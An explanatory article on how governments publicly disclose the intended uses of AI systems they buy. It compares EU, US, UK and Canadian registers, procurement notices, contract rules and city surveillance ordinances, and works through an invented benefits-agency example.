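# Public disclosure of intended uses in government AI procurement

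## What counts as an intended use, and where a purchase of AI leaves a public record

Public disclosure of intended uses in government AI procurement means publishing what officials plan to do with an artificial intelligence system when a government buys it. Many governments already publish the supplier, the price and a short description of what they buy under large contracts. That description largely makes the use clear for a bridge or a fleet of ambulances, but often not for AI. Under a single contract for a service that reads and writes text, an agency's staff can draft emails, translate letters or rank applicants for housing.

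Several governments have written disclosure rules specifically for AI. In the United States, an executive order of December 2020 required federal agencies to publish annual lists of the AI they use. British officials launched a standard form for such records in 2021, and Canada requires federal departments to publish impact assessments of automated decision systems. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, provides for a database of "high-risk" AI systems, which it defines mainly by listing sensitive areas of use such as policing, border control and access to public benefits. Such public lists are called AI registers, or inventories in the United States. Governments, suppliers and campaigners still disagree about use-specific disclosure, which means publishing a separate statement for each use of a system.

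In this debate, an intended use is the task a buyer wants an AI system to perform, whom or what the system will be used on, and how much weight its output will carry in the resulting decision.

### Product, contract, system and use

A product is what a supplier sells under a given name. A contract is the agreement to pay for it. One contract can cover dozens of products, or a single product bought through a reseller. A system is the product after someone has set it up by connecting it to files, giving it instructions, and opening it to staff. A use is what staff do with the system, and to whom.

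One AI system can have many uses, and an agency can start using AI without buying any. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, sets the rules for how they buy AI. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) does not cover common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor, or AI that a contractor uses on its own initiative. If the word processor later gains a button that summarises documents, staff can use AI in a new way, but the agency has no AI purchase to announce.

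### Two legal definitions

Rule-makers in Brussels and Washington define the use of an AI system differently, and the main difference is who does the describing.

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the setting and conditions of use. The provider states this use in its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. An agency that buys the system is a "deployer", and its plans are not part of the definition, so the intended purpose stays the same even if agencies buy the system for different reasons.

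The journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, described intended purpose as a concept typical of product-safety law and an odd fit for general-purpose AI, meaning models or products that can do many unrelated tasks. He reported that some providers were already excluding high-risk uses in their usage policies to limit their exposure to the rules. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the intended purpose as including them. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not help a provider whose marketing promotes that use. The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version will not bind the courts.

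American federal agencies report by "AI use case", which OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines as the "specific scenario in which AI is designed, developed, procured, or used" to advance an agency's mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public. The agency itself describes the problem it wants the AI to solve, the benefits it expects and the AI's outputs. One product can have several use cases, which do not depend on how the supplier markets it.

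The American definition comes closer to an intended use because the buyer supplies it, but it does not limit how broad a scenario may be. OMB lists twenty common uses of commercial AI that an agency may report once for all its offices (consolidated reporting). One of them, "generating first drafts of documents", could cover both a press release and a letter refusing somebody a pension, unless the agency recognises the letter as high-impact and reports it separately. The European definition has a stronger outside check, because market surveillance authorities can challenge a provider that describes its product too narrowly. By contrast, an American agency describing its own use answers mainly to OMB, which reviews submissions against a set of required fields.

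EU law does require buyers to describe their own use, but in a different document. Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies to assess the effect of most high-risk systems on fundamental rights before first using them. They must describe the process the system will serve, how often they will run it, which groups it is likely to affect, and how people will oversee it. The full assessment goes to a regulator, and Annex VIII calls for a summary of the findings in the EU database.

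### The stages of a purchase

The law firm Ashurst summarizes British procurement law as dividing a purchase into planning, tender, award, contract and implementation. For AI, it helps to split implementation further into pilot, deployment, change of use and retirement, because most of what an outsider wants to know happens after the contract is signed.

At the planning stage a buyer may issue a procurement notice, an official announcement about a public contract. British bodies that spend £100 million or more a year must publish details of the contracts worth at least £2 million that they plan over the next 18 months, according to *Module 2*, a government guide to the transparency rules. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies at this stage to identify the "reasonably foreseeable use cases" of the system and, as far as practicable, to judge whether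 any is likely to be high-impact. Federal policy treats AI as high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. The list of use cases may be the earliest written account of what the agency intends to do with the system, but OMB does not require anyone to publish it.

A tender includes a notice and usually a specification, which is often the fullest public description of the task. American agencies must also disclose in the solicitation, "when practicable", whether the planned use is high-impact or is reasonably likely to become so during the contract. This disclosure gives only the category of the use. When the contract is awarded, the public can learn who the supplier is. In Britain, buyers then attach the signed contract documents to a further notice, as instructed in *Notice types and sequences*,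 a guide on the government's tender portal, Find Tender.

OMB asks agencies to list an AI use case in the public inventory while they are still acquiring the system, and again during a pilot. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) exempts small, short pilots from its minimum safeguards if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, so a pilot can have a public entry but no impact assessment. Before fully deploying a high-impact use, the agency must complete the assessment, which starts from the AI's intended purpose and ends with the signature of the person accepting the risk. OMB requires agencies to document the assessment but lets them decide whether to publish it.

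A change of use, in which an agency puts a system bought for one task to another, leaves the least public record, because an agency that stays within its existing contract has no reason to issue a notice. OMB counts a significant change of intended purpose as a "significant modification", which calls for a new assessment if the use is high-impact. In Europe, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that a system designed for an ordinary task can enter the high-risk tier when someone repurposes it, and urges operators to work out beforehand which changes would trigger new duties. Both approaches depend on the buyer noticing that the use has changed. When a US agency retires a use, it reports this in one more inventory and may then drop the entry.

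Sensitive uses can go through all of these stages and be reported only in secret. OMB's inventory rules exempt the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. Under Article 49 of the AI Act, police, migration and border authorities will register high-risk systems in a closed section of the EU database, which only the Commission and certain national authorities may read. Legislators can also ask for a classified annex, a part of a report that only people with security clearance may read.

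### Five questions to put to any record

Each regime collects different facts under different names, so comparing them takes a common yardstick. Five questions will do.

1. Which product did the government buy, from whom and under which contract? With this answer an outsider can look up the price, the terms and other buyers of the same thing.
2. For what task? "Summarising letters from claimants" is an answer. "Improving efficiency" could describe any software ever sold.
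3. Applied to whom? The people who feel the effects may be applicants, travellers, patients or the agency's own staff, and they may never touch the system themselves.
4. With what weight in the decision? A caseworker may read an AI summary beside the original letter, or may see only the cases that the AI passes on.
5. Which uses has the buyer ruled out? For a general-purpose product this can be more informative than the list of permitted uses, which may have no end.

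How much weight the AI's output carries in a decision is the hardest question to answer, and it often determines whether a use is legally covered. Britain's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, the official guidance on its register, covers tools with "a significant influence" on a decision-making process. The American phrase, "a principal basis", looks narrower, and OMB's memorandum accepts that AI can be part of a benefits or policing process without meeting it. But the memorandum also warns that risk can arise even where the AI merely informs a decision, or performs a background task and silently takes no action.

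Governments seldom ask what an AI tool is not intended to do. An exception is the *Algorithmic transparency data standard*, the 2021 British template, which has a "scope" field for what the designers did and did not build the tool to do.

### An invented example

In this fictional example, a national benefits agency receives thousands of letters a week. It buys a general-purpose document-analysis service, which runs on a language model, to put a three-line summary above each letter. A year later, the claims department has a backlog, and a manager finds that the same service, given new instructions, can sort claim forms into a "straightforward" queue and a "needs checking" queue. People in the checking queue wait six weeks longer and have to send more documents. The agency signs nothing new because the licence already covers document analysis.

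Suppose the agency is fairly open. It publishes its notices and the contract, and it updates a register once a year. An outsider could then find these answers:

| Stage | Product, supplier, contract | Task | People | Weight | Uses ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning notice | None yet | "Document services" | None | None | None |
| Tender | None yet | Summarising letters | People who write in | Unclear | None |
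| Award and contract | Yes | Summarising letters | People who write in | Unclear | None |
| Pilot and deployment, with register entry | Yes | Summarising letters | People who write in | Staff also read the letter | None |
| Change of use, before the next update | Yes | Out of date | Out of date | Out of date | None |
| Change of use, after the update | Yes | Sorting claims | Claimants | Depends on the agency's candour | None |
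| Retirement, once the entry has gone | Yes, from the contract | Only the original task | Only the original group | None | None |

The register is most misleading to outsiders just after an agency changes how it uses AI, because the old description can remain there for as long as a year. During that time, somebody with a stalled claim could read that the agency uses AI to summarise letters and reasonably conclude that AI had nothing to do with the delay. The outdated entry would mislead that person more than no entry.

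In the United States, OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for deciding benefit claims. The manager may reply that the queue only orders the work and a human decides every case. An official who agrees must say so in writing to the chief AI officer, and the agency should normally publish a summary of that determination. The outsider would then know how much the agency says its decisions rely on the AI, though somebody waiting six extra weeks might dispute it.

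Under European law, an agency may have to write less about its own use of an AI system when the supplier describes the system more vaguely. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, postponed the high-risk duties for systems in the AI Act's listed areas to 2 December 2027 and left the definition of intended purpose unchanged. Suppose the claims-sorting happens after that date and counts as evaluating people's eligibility for benefits. If the supplier had consistently limited its service to summarising correspondence, the agency has changed the intended purpose. Under *Article 25* of the Act, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must register a purpose in its own words. If the supplier had advertised the service for documents of every kind, the European Commission's draft reading would include claims-sorting in the intended purpose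 from the day of sale, so the agency would not have changed that purpose. It would register as a deployer, link to the supplier's broad description, and add its assessment summaries.

### Four views on what to publish

There are four views on what the public should have learned about that benefits agency, and when. Advocates of registers want an entry for every significant use, which would include the sorting queue whether or not any money changed hands. Advocates of disclosure at the point of purchase want the tender and contract to state the uses and exclusions, while the terms are still open and a supplier can still refuse. A more sceptical camp holds that nobody can list every use of general-purpose AI, because staff invent new ones weekly, and would have governments publish broad categories and rules of conduct. Others accept detailed reporting of each use but would limit reports on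 sensitive uses, such as those in policing or defence, to overseers with security clearance. The four camps disagree about when a use becomes definite enough to describe, how precisely uses can be separated, and whether the public or only a cleared overseer needs the information. They also give different weight to the staff time required, the problem of outdated entries, and the risk that fraudsters or foreign intelligence services will study the record more closely than citizens do.

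## The case for publishing every significant use in a register

The case for registers is that they would disclose uses like the benefits agency's sorting queue, which would not appear in any tender or contract. Officials in Europe and the United States adopted the idea of a public register within about two months of each other in 2020.

### The first registers

On 28 September 2020, Amsterdam and Helsinki each opened an online register of the algorithms it used. *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems* (Wray, 2020) lists some of the first entries. Helsinki had chatbots that recommended books or answered questions about pregnancy and parking, and a system for managing library stock. Amsterdam had software that monitored parking, sorted residents' complaints into categories, and ranked reports for investigation. According to VentureBeat's *Amsterdam and Helsinki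 launch algorithm registries to bring transparency*, each entry covered the training data, what the city did with the algorithm, and how staff used its predictions. Touria Meliani, Amsterdam's deputy mayor, wrote of the city's algorithms on Twitter that "everyone has the right to know which ones we use" (translated in *Amsterdam and Helsinki Launch Algorithm and AI Register*).

Meeri Haataja, chief executive of Saidot, the Finnish company that built both registers, made the case with two co-authors in a 2020 white paper, *Public AI Registers*, summarised on openresearch.amsterdam. The paper argues that citizens of a democracy may see and criticise how officials use public authority, and that this should still hold when officials automate their work. It says every citizen should have "understandable and up-to-date information about how algorithms affect their lives". Governments would publish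 the purpose, impacts, data and risks of every algorithmic system, along with the human oversight and the steps taken against discrimination, from development until the city dismantled the system. In practice, city departments could choose whether to take part. Haataja said in The Batch's *Transparency for Smart Cities* that they were doing so to build and keep citizens' trust.

The American version was compulsory from the start. Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2020, required each federal agency to prepare an inventory of its current and planned "non-classified and non-sensitive use cases of AI". Until then, outsiders had only rough counts. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 census that found 157 uses at 64 of 142 agencies. Congress later wrote the duty into law through the Advancing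 American AI Act. The cities had listed algorithms, but the order required agencies to list use cases, which brought the federal inventory closer to use-specific disclosure.

### People cannot contest a system they do not know about

Claimants cannot challenge a score if they do not know it was used. In her MIT thesis, *Beyond the "Black Box"*, Maya Murad wrote that many people do not know that algorithms help decide their access to benefits, and that disclosure often comes only after a system's faults are exposed, frequently by public interest groups.

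Freedom-of-information laws help people who already know what to ask for. *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena, 2024), a report for the intergovernmental Global Partnership on AI, gives an example from Spain, where the social security administration has used a model since 2018 to prioritise appointments for people on sick leave. Outsiders learned about the model through a formal request and an investigation that included interviews with people who had access to the algorithm. Even then, they could establish little about how it worked or whether it served its purpose. A register entry might have disclosed that the model existed without anyone having to request the information, though it probably would not have answered those further questions.

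In *AI Accountability Starts with Government Transparency*, Langevin (2025) argues that unless US agencies report their uses of AI, people cannot challenge wrong decisions and agencies have little incentive to correct them. She imagines a veteran who changes bank details and misses the next benefit payment because an AI model has wrongly flagged the change as fraud. The model is real, and Langevin, a policy specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington nonprofit, knew about it because the Department of Veterans Affairs had reported it in its inventory.

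In her story, however, the veteran learns about the AI by phoning the department. The inventory helped Langevin, who had reason to read it. *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom*, from the Open Government Partnership, which brings together governments and civil society groups, describes similar findings from research for the British register. Members of the public told officials that they were glad to have such records but might not seek them out, and wanted specialists to scrutinise them on the public's behalf. British officials therefore split each record into two tiers. The first, in the words of the official who leads the work, covers "what the algorithmic tool does and why it is used". The second gives specialists technical details, data, risks and procurement information.

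The argument that publication helps people challenge government uses of AI depends on intermediaries such as journalists, lawyers and charities reading the entries and acting on them, which critics doubt will happen. The Dutch government's *About the Algorithm Register* lists organisations and media alongside citizens as able to check whether the state follows the law.

For the veteran with the missing payment, a line in the decision letter would be more useful than a register. Since 2016, France has required any individual decision based on algorithmic processing to include a statement telling the person so. But a notice reaches one person, usually after the decision. A charity cannot use it to find out how many offices use similar software, and nobody can learn from it about a system that is still in a pilot. Advocates can reasonably ask for both notices and a register.

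### One product, several uses

If a benefits agency switched an AI product from summarising letters to sorting claims, a register that listed only products would not change. Outsiders might worry about the summaries or overlook the sorting, without being able to tell which reaction was right. A register with an entry for each use would describe the sorting separately, and the agency would have to say whether it is high-impact.

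In the federal inventory, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives and the American office of Interpol, both part of the Justice Department, each reported a use of Thomson Reuters CLEAR, a commercial tool for searching records about people and businesses. A list of the department's products would need to include CLEAR only once. But both offices used the product's name as the title of their entry, so readers have to rely on the other fields to tell the two uses apart. Reporting by use makes it possible to describe each task, but the agency still has to write the description.

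The French experience suggests that a purchasing department could not supply these descriptions alone. Officials at Etalab, the French government's open-data team, found that the specialists who used the tools had most of the information, according to the Open Government Partnership's *Building Public Algorithm Registers*. Building a register also took the time of lawyers, technical teams and data protection officers. The French lesson was that "resources are scarce and prioritizing is essential", so governments should start where transparency would be most useful.

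Supporters of registers disagree about which uses to include. During the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, AlgorithmWatch (2023), a Berlin nonprofit, asked for the registration of all uses by public authorities, "regardless of their level of risk". It argued that authorities hold sensitive personal data, that their decisions have serious effects on people, and that their first duty is to protect fundamental rights. A universal rule would also prevent agencies from avoiding publication by calling a use minor, but it would produce many more entries. Canada's federal register leaves out AI inside low-risk commercial products, such as spell checkers, and few people would miss those entries. Products such as the document service are harder to handle because they start out low-risk and acquire a more serious use later. A threshold set by product would miss the change, so a government that wants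 to register only significant uses has to assess each use separately and reassess it when it changes.

### Duplicate spending and what vendors learn

Governments also have their own reasons to keep a register. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena's eight arguments for algorithmic transparency include avoiding duplicated costs, learning from other public bodies, and showing technology companies what governments want to buy. In *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025), the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat said that its list of more than 400 systems would help "reduce duplication" and help departments find ways to work more efficiently. The responsible minister, Shafqat Ali, called the register "an important step in building public trust".

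In March 2025, while officials were reviewing the reporting rules, the Federation of American Scientists (2025) and 16 other organisations, including Mozilla and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, asked the Trump administration to keep the inventories at their existing level of detail. Their commercial argument was that the inventory "provides visibility into the government's AI needs", which helps businesses fit their products to government priorities. They also pointed out that Trump's first administration had started the inventories, in part to build public confidence in AI.

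The duplication argument is a weaker case for publication, because officials can spot duplicates in an internal list. Vendors need a public list, but most registers give them only part of the information they would want. *Transparencia algorítmica en los Estados* (Gutiérrez, 2026), a presentation on public registers worldwide, lists the ten most common fields, including the system's name and tasks, the responsible unit, its stage of development, its data sources and whether outside developers built it. Gutiérrez says that information on costs, procurement, audits, results and effects is missing. An official could therefore see that two departments run similar chatbots but not what each one pays, and a vendor could see the demand but not the contract that might come up for renewal.

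### How many governments keep a register

Counts of registers vary widely because researchers count different things. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena found 83 registers in 2024, 75 of them active. They included lists from cities, individual agencies, universities and campaign groups. National public bodies had published 49 of the 83, and 37 of the active ones were American, largely because each federal agency posts its own. Some lists do not last, such as a Colombian government dashboard that went offline in May 2023 after officials failed to renew the software licence.

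Far fewer governments require their agencies to contribute. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports on a survey of 36 member countries, in which the United States and Germany did not take part. Australia, Canada and Estonia had a mandatory central repository of AI use cases, and ten more countries had a voluntary one. Only six had a public register. The answers cover 2023 and 2024, so they miss later changes such as Canada's November 2025 register. The OECD also warns that optional reporting may leave the public registers incomplete.

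Disclosure is about as rare in a wider group of countries. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries on evidence up to September 2025 and found that 18% required disclosure of the government's own algorithmic systems, the lowest share for any policy it measured, while 58% had some framework on the transparency of AI in general. The index is a count of rules and the OECD figure of six is a count of working registers, so a country can appear in one tally and not the other.

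### What registers are built to show

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) is the broadest comparison of what registers contain. It draws on 8,368 records from 17 registers and other inventories, covering 72 countries. More than two-fifths of the records (3,611) came from the United States. Because each register has its own form, Das and Guha matched the questions to 23 common fields and checked which forms had each field. They merged two inventories that came from the same source, leaving 16 forms to compare.

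| Field | Forms that include it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Name of the system | 16 |
| Responsible organisation | 16 |
| Type of technology | 15 |
| Description | 14 |
| Stage, such as pilot or in operation | 14 |
| Risks | 2 (Netherlands, United States) |
| Legal basis | 2 (France, Netherlands) |
| Outside evaluation | 2 (France, United States) |
| How to appeal | 1 (United States) |

The founders of the city registers wanted governments to publish risks, and Langevin's argument is about challenging decisions, but few national forms have room for information on risks or challenges. None of the 23 fields covers uses that the buyer has ruled out. On average, two forms shared only about half of the fields that appeared in either, and forms adopted around the same time were not significantly more alike.

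Das and Guha distinguish two reasons a fact may be missing. In a "structural omission", the form has no field for it. In a "reporting omission", the field exists but the agency has left it empty. Canada's form, for example, has no field for appeals, so the lack of information about appeals in its register tells an outsider nothing about the department. The American inventory does have an appeals field, so an outsider who finds it empty can ask the agency that filed the entry why. Rule-makers have to change the form to fix a structural omission, while agencies have to complete it to fix a reporting omission.

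The American form is the broadest, with 21 of the 23 fields, but has the lowest mean completion, 54.9%. Argentina's five fields and Singapore's eight were complete in every record. Ranking by completion alone would favor governments that ask fewer questions. The average American record has roughly eleven or twelve answers, more than twice as many as Argentina's form can hold. Some American gaps may also be legitimate, because agencies have to answer certain questions only for certain uses. Das and colleagues recommend that the public files distinguish between kinds of missing answer, so that readers can tell whether a question did not apply, or the agency ignored it or withheld the answer.

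A register can also lack whole entries, and readers cannot tell this from the register alone. Das and Guha compared national registers with international lists covering the same countries. The Dutch register had 1,507 records and Public Sector Tech Watch, a European catalogue, had 168 Dutch ones, but they could match only nine. For Britain they matched six, from lists of 133 and 135. The overlap was larger for Norway, where 48 of the catalogue's 65 records were also in the national list. Different names and definitions probably hide some matches, and Das and Guha do not treat either list as the correct one. Still, someone who finds no entry in a register cannot safely conclude that the government is not using AI. This is a serious gap in the argument from contestation, which depends on people being able to find out that a system exists.

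Most records also describe systems that officials have already started to build or use. Of the systems with a recorded stage, 49.5% were in operation, 26.9% in development, 16.6% in a pilot and 0.3% planned. Some entries in development may concern purchases still under way, but readers will rarely find a use in a register early enough to object before the government commits money to it.

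## The case for disclosure at the point of purchase

Unlike most register entries, a tender describes something the government has not yet bought. If it states the intended use, people can object before the government signs the contract.

Kim and Kesari (2026) argue in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* that American states should act at the point of purchase. While a supplier is still competing for a sale, a government can ask for audit rights, bias tests or limits on what happens to its data. After signing, reopening the core terms is costly and legally complex. The contracts also last a long time, averaging seven years in a collection of more than 600 state AI contracts compiled by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington nonprofit.

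Kim and Kesari's main example is a system with fraud-detection software that Michigan bought in 2013 to run its unemployment insurance. By 2015 it had wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud. According to them, neither the contract for that system nor the one for its replacement had meaningful provisions on transparency, bias testing or independent audits. A testing clause would have helped only if Michigan had run the tests and acted on the results, but it would have given officials the right to demand tests.

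Such clauses are uncommon. Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Of these provisions, 77% were boilerplate and 5.3% concerned transparency, a category that covers audit rights and reporting duties. Transparency provisions help the buyer understand the system, but the public may still learn nothing about it.

### How a stated use can bind

A use described in a tender helps define the scope of the contract. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the American government's purchasing rulebook, buying additional services outside the scope of an existing contract counts as a new purchase, which the agency usually has to announce. A change within the scope does not count as a new purchase. *FAR Overhaul*, the version agencies follow while officials formally rewrite the rulebook, contains this distinction.

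Suppose the benefits agency's tender had asked for "three-line summaries of incoming letters". Paying the supplier to build a claims-sorting queue would then arguably fall outside the contract, and the agency would have to publish a notice. If the tender had asked for "document analysis", the contract would cover the queue. Neither wording would require a notice for what the manager did in the original example, because it involved no purchase.

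The stated use also binds the supplier more than the agency. A supplier that promises to summarise letters must deliver a system that can do so, but the agency can put that system to other uses unless the contract forbids them, and some contracts expressly permit any lawful use. Rival bidders can challenge a purchase that departs from the tender. Claimants in the slow queue usually cannot, so they would depend on a challenge from a bidder that happened to want the work.

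### What each government must publish

The rules in force in 2026 differ in the value at which publication starts and in whether outsiders get the contract itself.

| Government | Where notices appear | Value at which the main duty starts | Copy of the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | SAM.gov | Over $20,000 before a tender; over $25,000 for certain awards | No general duty |
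| United Kingdom | Find a Tender | £135,018 for central government, £207,720 for most other bodies | Yes, over £5 million |
| European Union | Tenders Electronic Daily | €140,000 for central government, €216,000 for most other bodies | No EU-wide duty |
| Canada (federal) | CanadaBuys for tenders; the open government portal for contracts | Trade-agreement thresholds for tenders; over C$10,000 for contracts | No general duty |

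American officials post notices on SAM.gov, the federal website for contract opportunities. After an award above $25,000, they have to post a notice only if a trade agreement covers the purchase or subcontractors are likely to get some of the work. The notice must describe the goods or services and give the contracting office, the contractor, the amount and the date. Officials can include the intended use in the description but do not have to. In June 2026 the government proposed making it optional to announce awards above $5.5 million separately, for example in press releases. These announcements often contain more information than the SAM.gov notices, according to the National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026).

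Britain goes furthest. *PPN 023* (2025), a government note to buyers, set the current thresholds. Buyers must publish a notice within 30 days of signing most contracts, and a copy of any contract worth more than £5 million within 90 days (*Contract Details Notices*, official guidance). Welsh and Northern Irish authorities are largely exempt from publishing the copy. The Procurement Act 2023 turned publishing contracts from a matter of policy and guidance into a legal duty, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Buyers that significantly change a contract worth over £5 million must also publish the modified contract or details of the change, according to *The Procurement Act 2023*, a guide by the law firm Trowers & Hamlins.

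*A Complete Guide to New Legislative Requirements under the Procurement Act 2023* (2026) describes British duties that took effect in 2026. Buyers must publish quarterly lists of payments above £30,000 and, under most contracts worth more than £5 million, yearly notices rating the supplier on three performance measures. Unlike a tender, these records could show outsiders whether the government is still paying for a system and how well it thinks the supplier is doing. If one of the measures were the share of AI summaries that staff had to correct, the notices would also show how people used the output. But the payment rule covers only purchases that began on or after 1 April 2026, and a buyer that pays £20,000 every month never has to list the payments. Many software subscriptions are paid for in regular instalments like these.

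For purchases above the EU thresholds, public buyers announce the tender and the result on Tenders Electronic Daily, the EU's procurement website. National rules cover smaller purchases. Canadian departments advertise open tenders on CanadaBuys, and the Access to Information Act requires them to publish a quarterly list of contracts over C$10,000. The list gives each contract's supplier, date and value. It usually describes the work by a standard accounting category, such as software or consulting, which is too general to identify the intended use.

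### Four purchases and what they disclosed

In June 2025 the US Department of Defense announced a $200 million agreement with OpenAI to develop prototypes of advanced AI for "warfighting and enterprise domains", a phrase that covers both combat and office work. The announcement gave the supplier, the amount and the agreement number. It did not identify the people affected or how much weight the AI's output would carry, and it excluded no uses. The department used an "other transaction", a form of agreement to which the Federal Acquisition Regulation does not apply.

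In January 2023, NHS England, which runs the health service in England, opened a tender for software to connect data held by hospitals and local health bodies. It named five use cases: planned care, care coordination, vaccination, population health and the supply chain. Outsiders could therefore tell that the software would affect patients, but not whether a heading such as "population health" covered a score that might decide which patients a clinic calls first.

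The EU's border control system had a narrow task from the start. In 2020 eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's border and police databases, hired the French companies IDEMIA and Sopra Steria to build a shared system for matching fingerprints and faces, mainly those of travellers from outside the EU. EU legislation determines what a border guard does after a match and who else may search the data, so a reader would need both the contract notice and the legislation to answer all five questions.

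In 2018, the Canadian government invited AI companies to qualify for a list of suppliers from which departments could later buy. There were no specific uses to describe yet, so the notice listed categories such as "insights and predictive modelling". Companies could see what kinds of work to expect, but citizens would have had to wait for the individual contracts to learn the intended uses.

Many purchases are harder to find than these four. The EU's product codes, which British buyers also use, date from 2008 and have no category for AI, so a researcher has to guess the words an official put in the title. A search for "artificial intelligence" would miss a purchase described as "case management software".

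Intended uses are harder to find under framework agreements, in which a government agrees terms with one or more suppliers and many offices place orders later. Under *Contract Details Notices*, British buyers need to describe the subject matter only as far as they know it, because they may not know everything that offices will order. British offices must still publish a notice for each large order. In the United States, *FAR Overhaul* exempts orders under task-order contracts from notices both before and after award, although federal spending data may still show the supplier and the price. American states have a similar problem. Kim and Kesari found that more than four in five of the contracts in EPIC's collection came through NASPO ValuePoint, a buying programme in which one state negotiates terms that others adopt. A county that joins inherits the lead state's description, which may have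 been written years earlier for a different task.

AI may also cost too little to cross a spending threshold. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, each agreed to supply their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. That price doesn't show how many people will use the chatbots or what for. Agencies also get AI as part of other products. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, a small federal agency, reported in its *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025) that its staff used AI in "Microsoft 365 apps" to edit images and other public affairs materials. A contract for office software would not show that use.

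An agency sometimes uses a model through a contract with a company other than the model's developer. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* cites Wall Street Journal reports that the Defense Department used Anthropic's Claude, through its contract with the data-analysis company Palantir, to help with the operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Someone reading only the department's contracts with Anthropic would have missed this arrangement.

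### Cities that vote before they buy

More than twenty American cities and counties have gone well beyond notices by passing surveillance ordinances, starting with Santa Clara County, California, in 2016. These ordinances cover technology such as licence-plate readers, camera networks and face recognition. In the strict version, a police department must publish a use policy and an impact report before it buys the technology, and the elected council must then vote on it in public. The department must also report back every year.

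These laws cover more of the five questions than any procurement notice does. In San Francisco, the policy must list both authorised and expressly prohibited uses. San Francisco and Oakland also require a new vote before a department uses the technology for a purpose the council has not approved, so a change of use would need approval even if it involved no spending. The council can also refuse to approve a use, which readers of a SAM.gov notice cannot do.

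Some police officers have got around restrictions on face recognition by asking other forces to run searches for them. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that San Francisco officers had done this at least five times after the city banned its own departments from using the technology in 2019. The police said the searches produced no matches. The city had controlled what its officers could buy and operate, but that did not stop them from using other forces' searches.

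Departments may also comply while revealing little. New York's 2020 law requires the police to publish policies but does not require a council vote. In 2022, the city's inspector general for the police found that the department had grouped different technologies under single policies and used general language. Such a policy, like a register of products, need not distinguish one use from another.

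Officials may not know that they are buying AI. Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft studied Seattle's ordinance in 2019 and found cases in which city employees did not recognise that a surveillance technology relied on machine learning. The ordinance had still required those employees to describe the technology in detail, so the researchers had a description to check.

The definitions can also be too broad. San Francisco's ban on face recognition initially covered the feature that unlocks an iPhone, so the city amended it in 2019 to let staff have the phones. In San Diego, officials complained that their ordinance held up routine purchases, and the council loosened it in 2024. A council can vote on a dozen camera systems, but voting on every office product with an AI feature would be much harder, and a city that tried would probably end up approving them in bulk.

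A public vote does not guarantee restraint either. In 2023 San Diego's council approved street cameras with licence-plate readers after the city's privacy board voted against them. Still, residents knew about the plan and the board's objections before the police had the cameras, which is what advocates of early disclosure want.

### What suppliers write when a buyer asks

Most local governments have neither an ordinance nor the staff to examine each product, so many ask the supplier to explain it. The GovAI Coalition, a network of state and local agencies that San José launched in 2023, publishes a standard form for this, the AI FactSheet. It has 23 open questions on topics such as the system's purpose, training data and performance.

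Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies. Two reviewers scored the forms on a three-point scale for how much information they contained. Suppliers did best on the uses and limits of their product, where 16 forms got the top score. Many described the task clearly, such as supporting permit applications or detecting urban blight. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score, and one supplier wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods". Reporting on performance was little better, as 21 forms gave no results, though most of these mentioned some kind of measurement.

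This is somewhat encouraging for use-specific disclosure. Suppliers are willing to say what a product is for, partly because they see little risk in publishing this information and buyers need it to judge whether the product fits. But fewer than half the forms got the top score even here, and the reviewers scored how informative the answers were without checking whether they were true. The sample also came from suppliers that had chosen to deal with the coalition.

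The bigger limitation is that the supplier writes the description, as with intended purpose in European law. A FactSheet for the benefits agency's document service could be accurate and still omit the claims queue. When asked when its system would perform poorly, one supplier answered that outcomes "totally depend on the use case". An agency could treat this answer as evasive, or as a request to explain how it plans to use the system.

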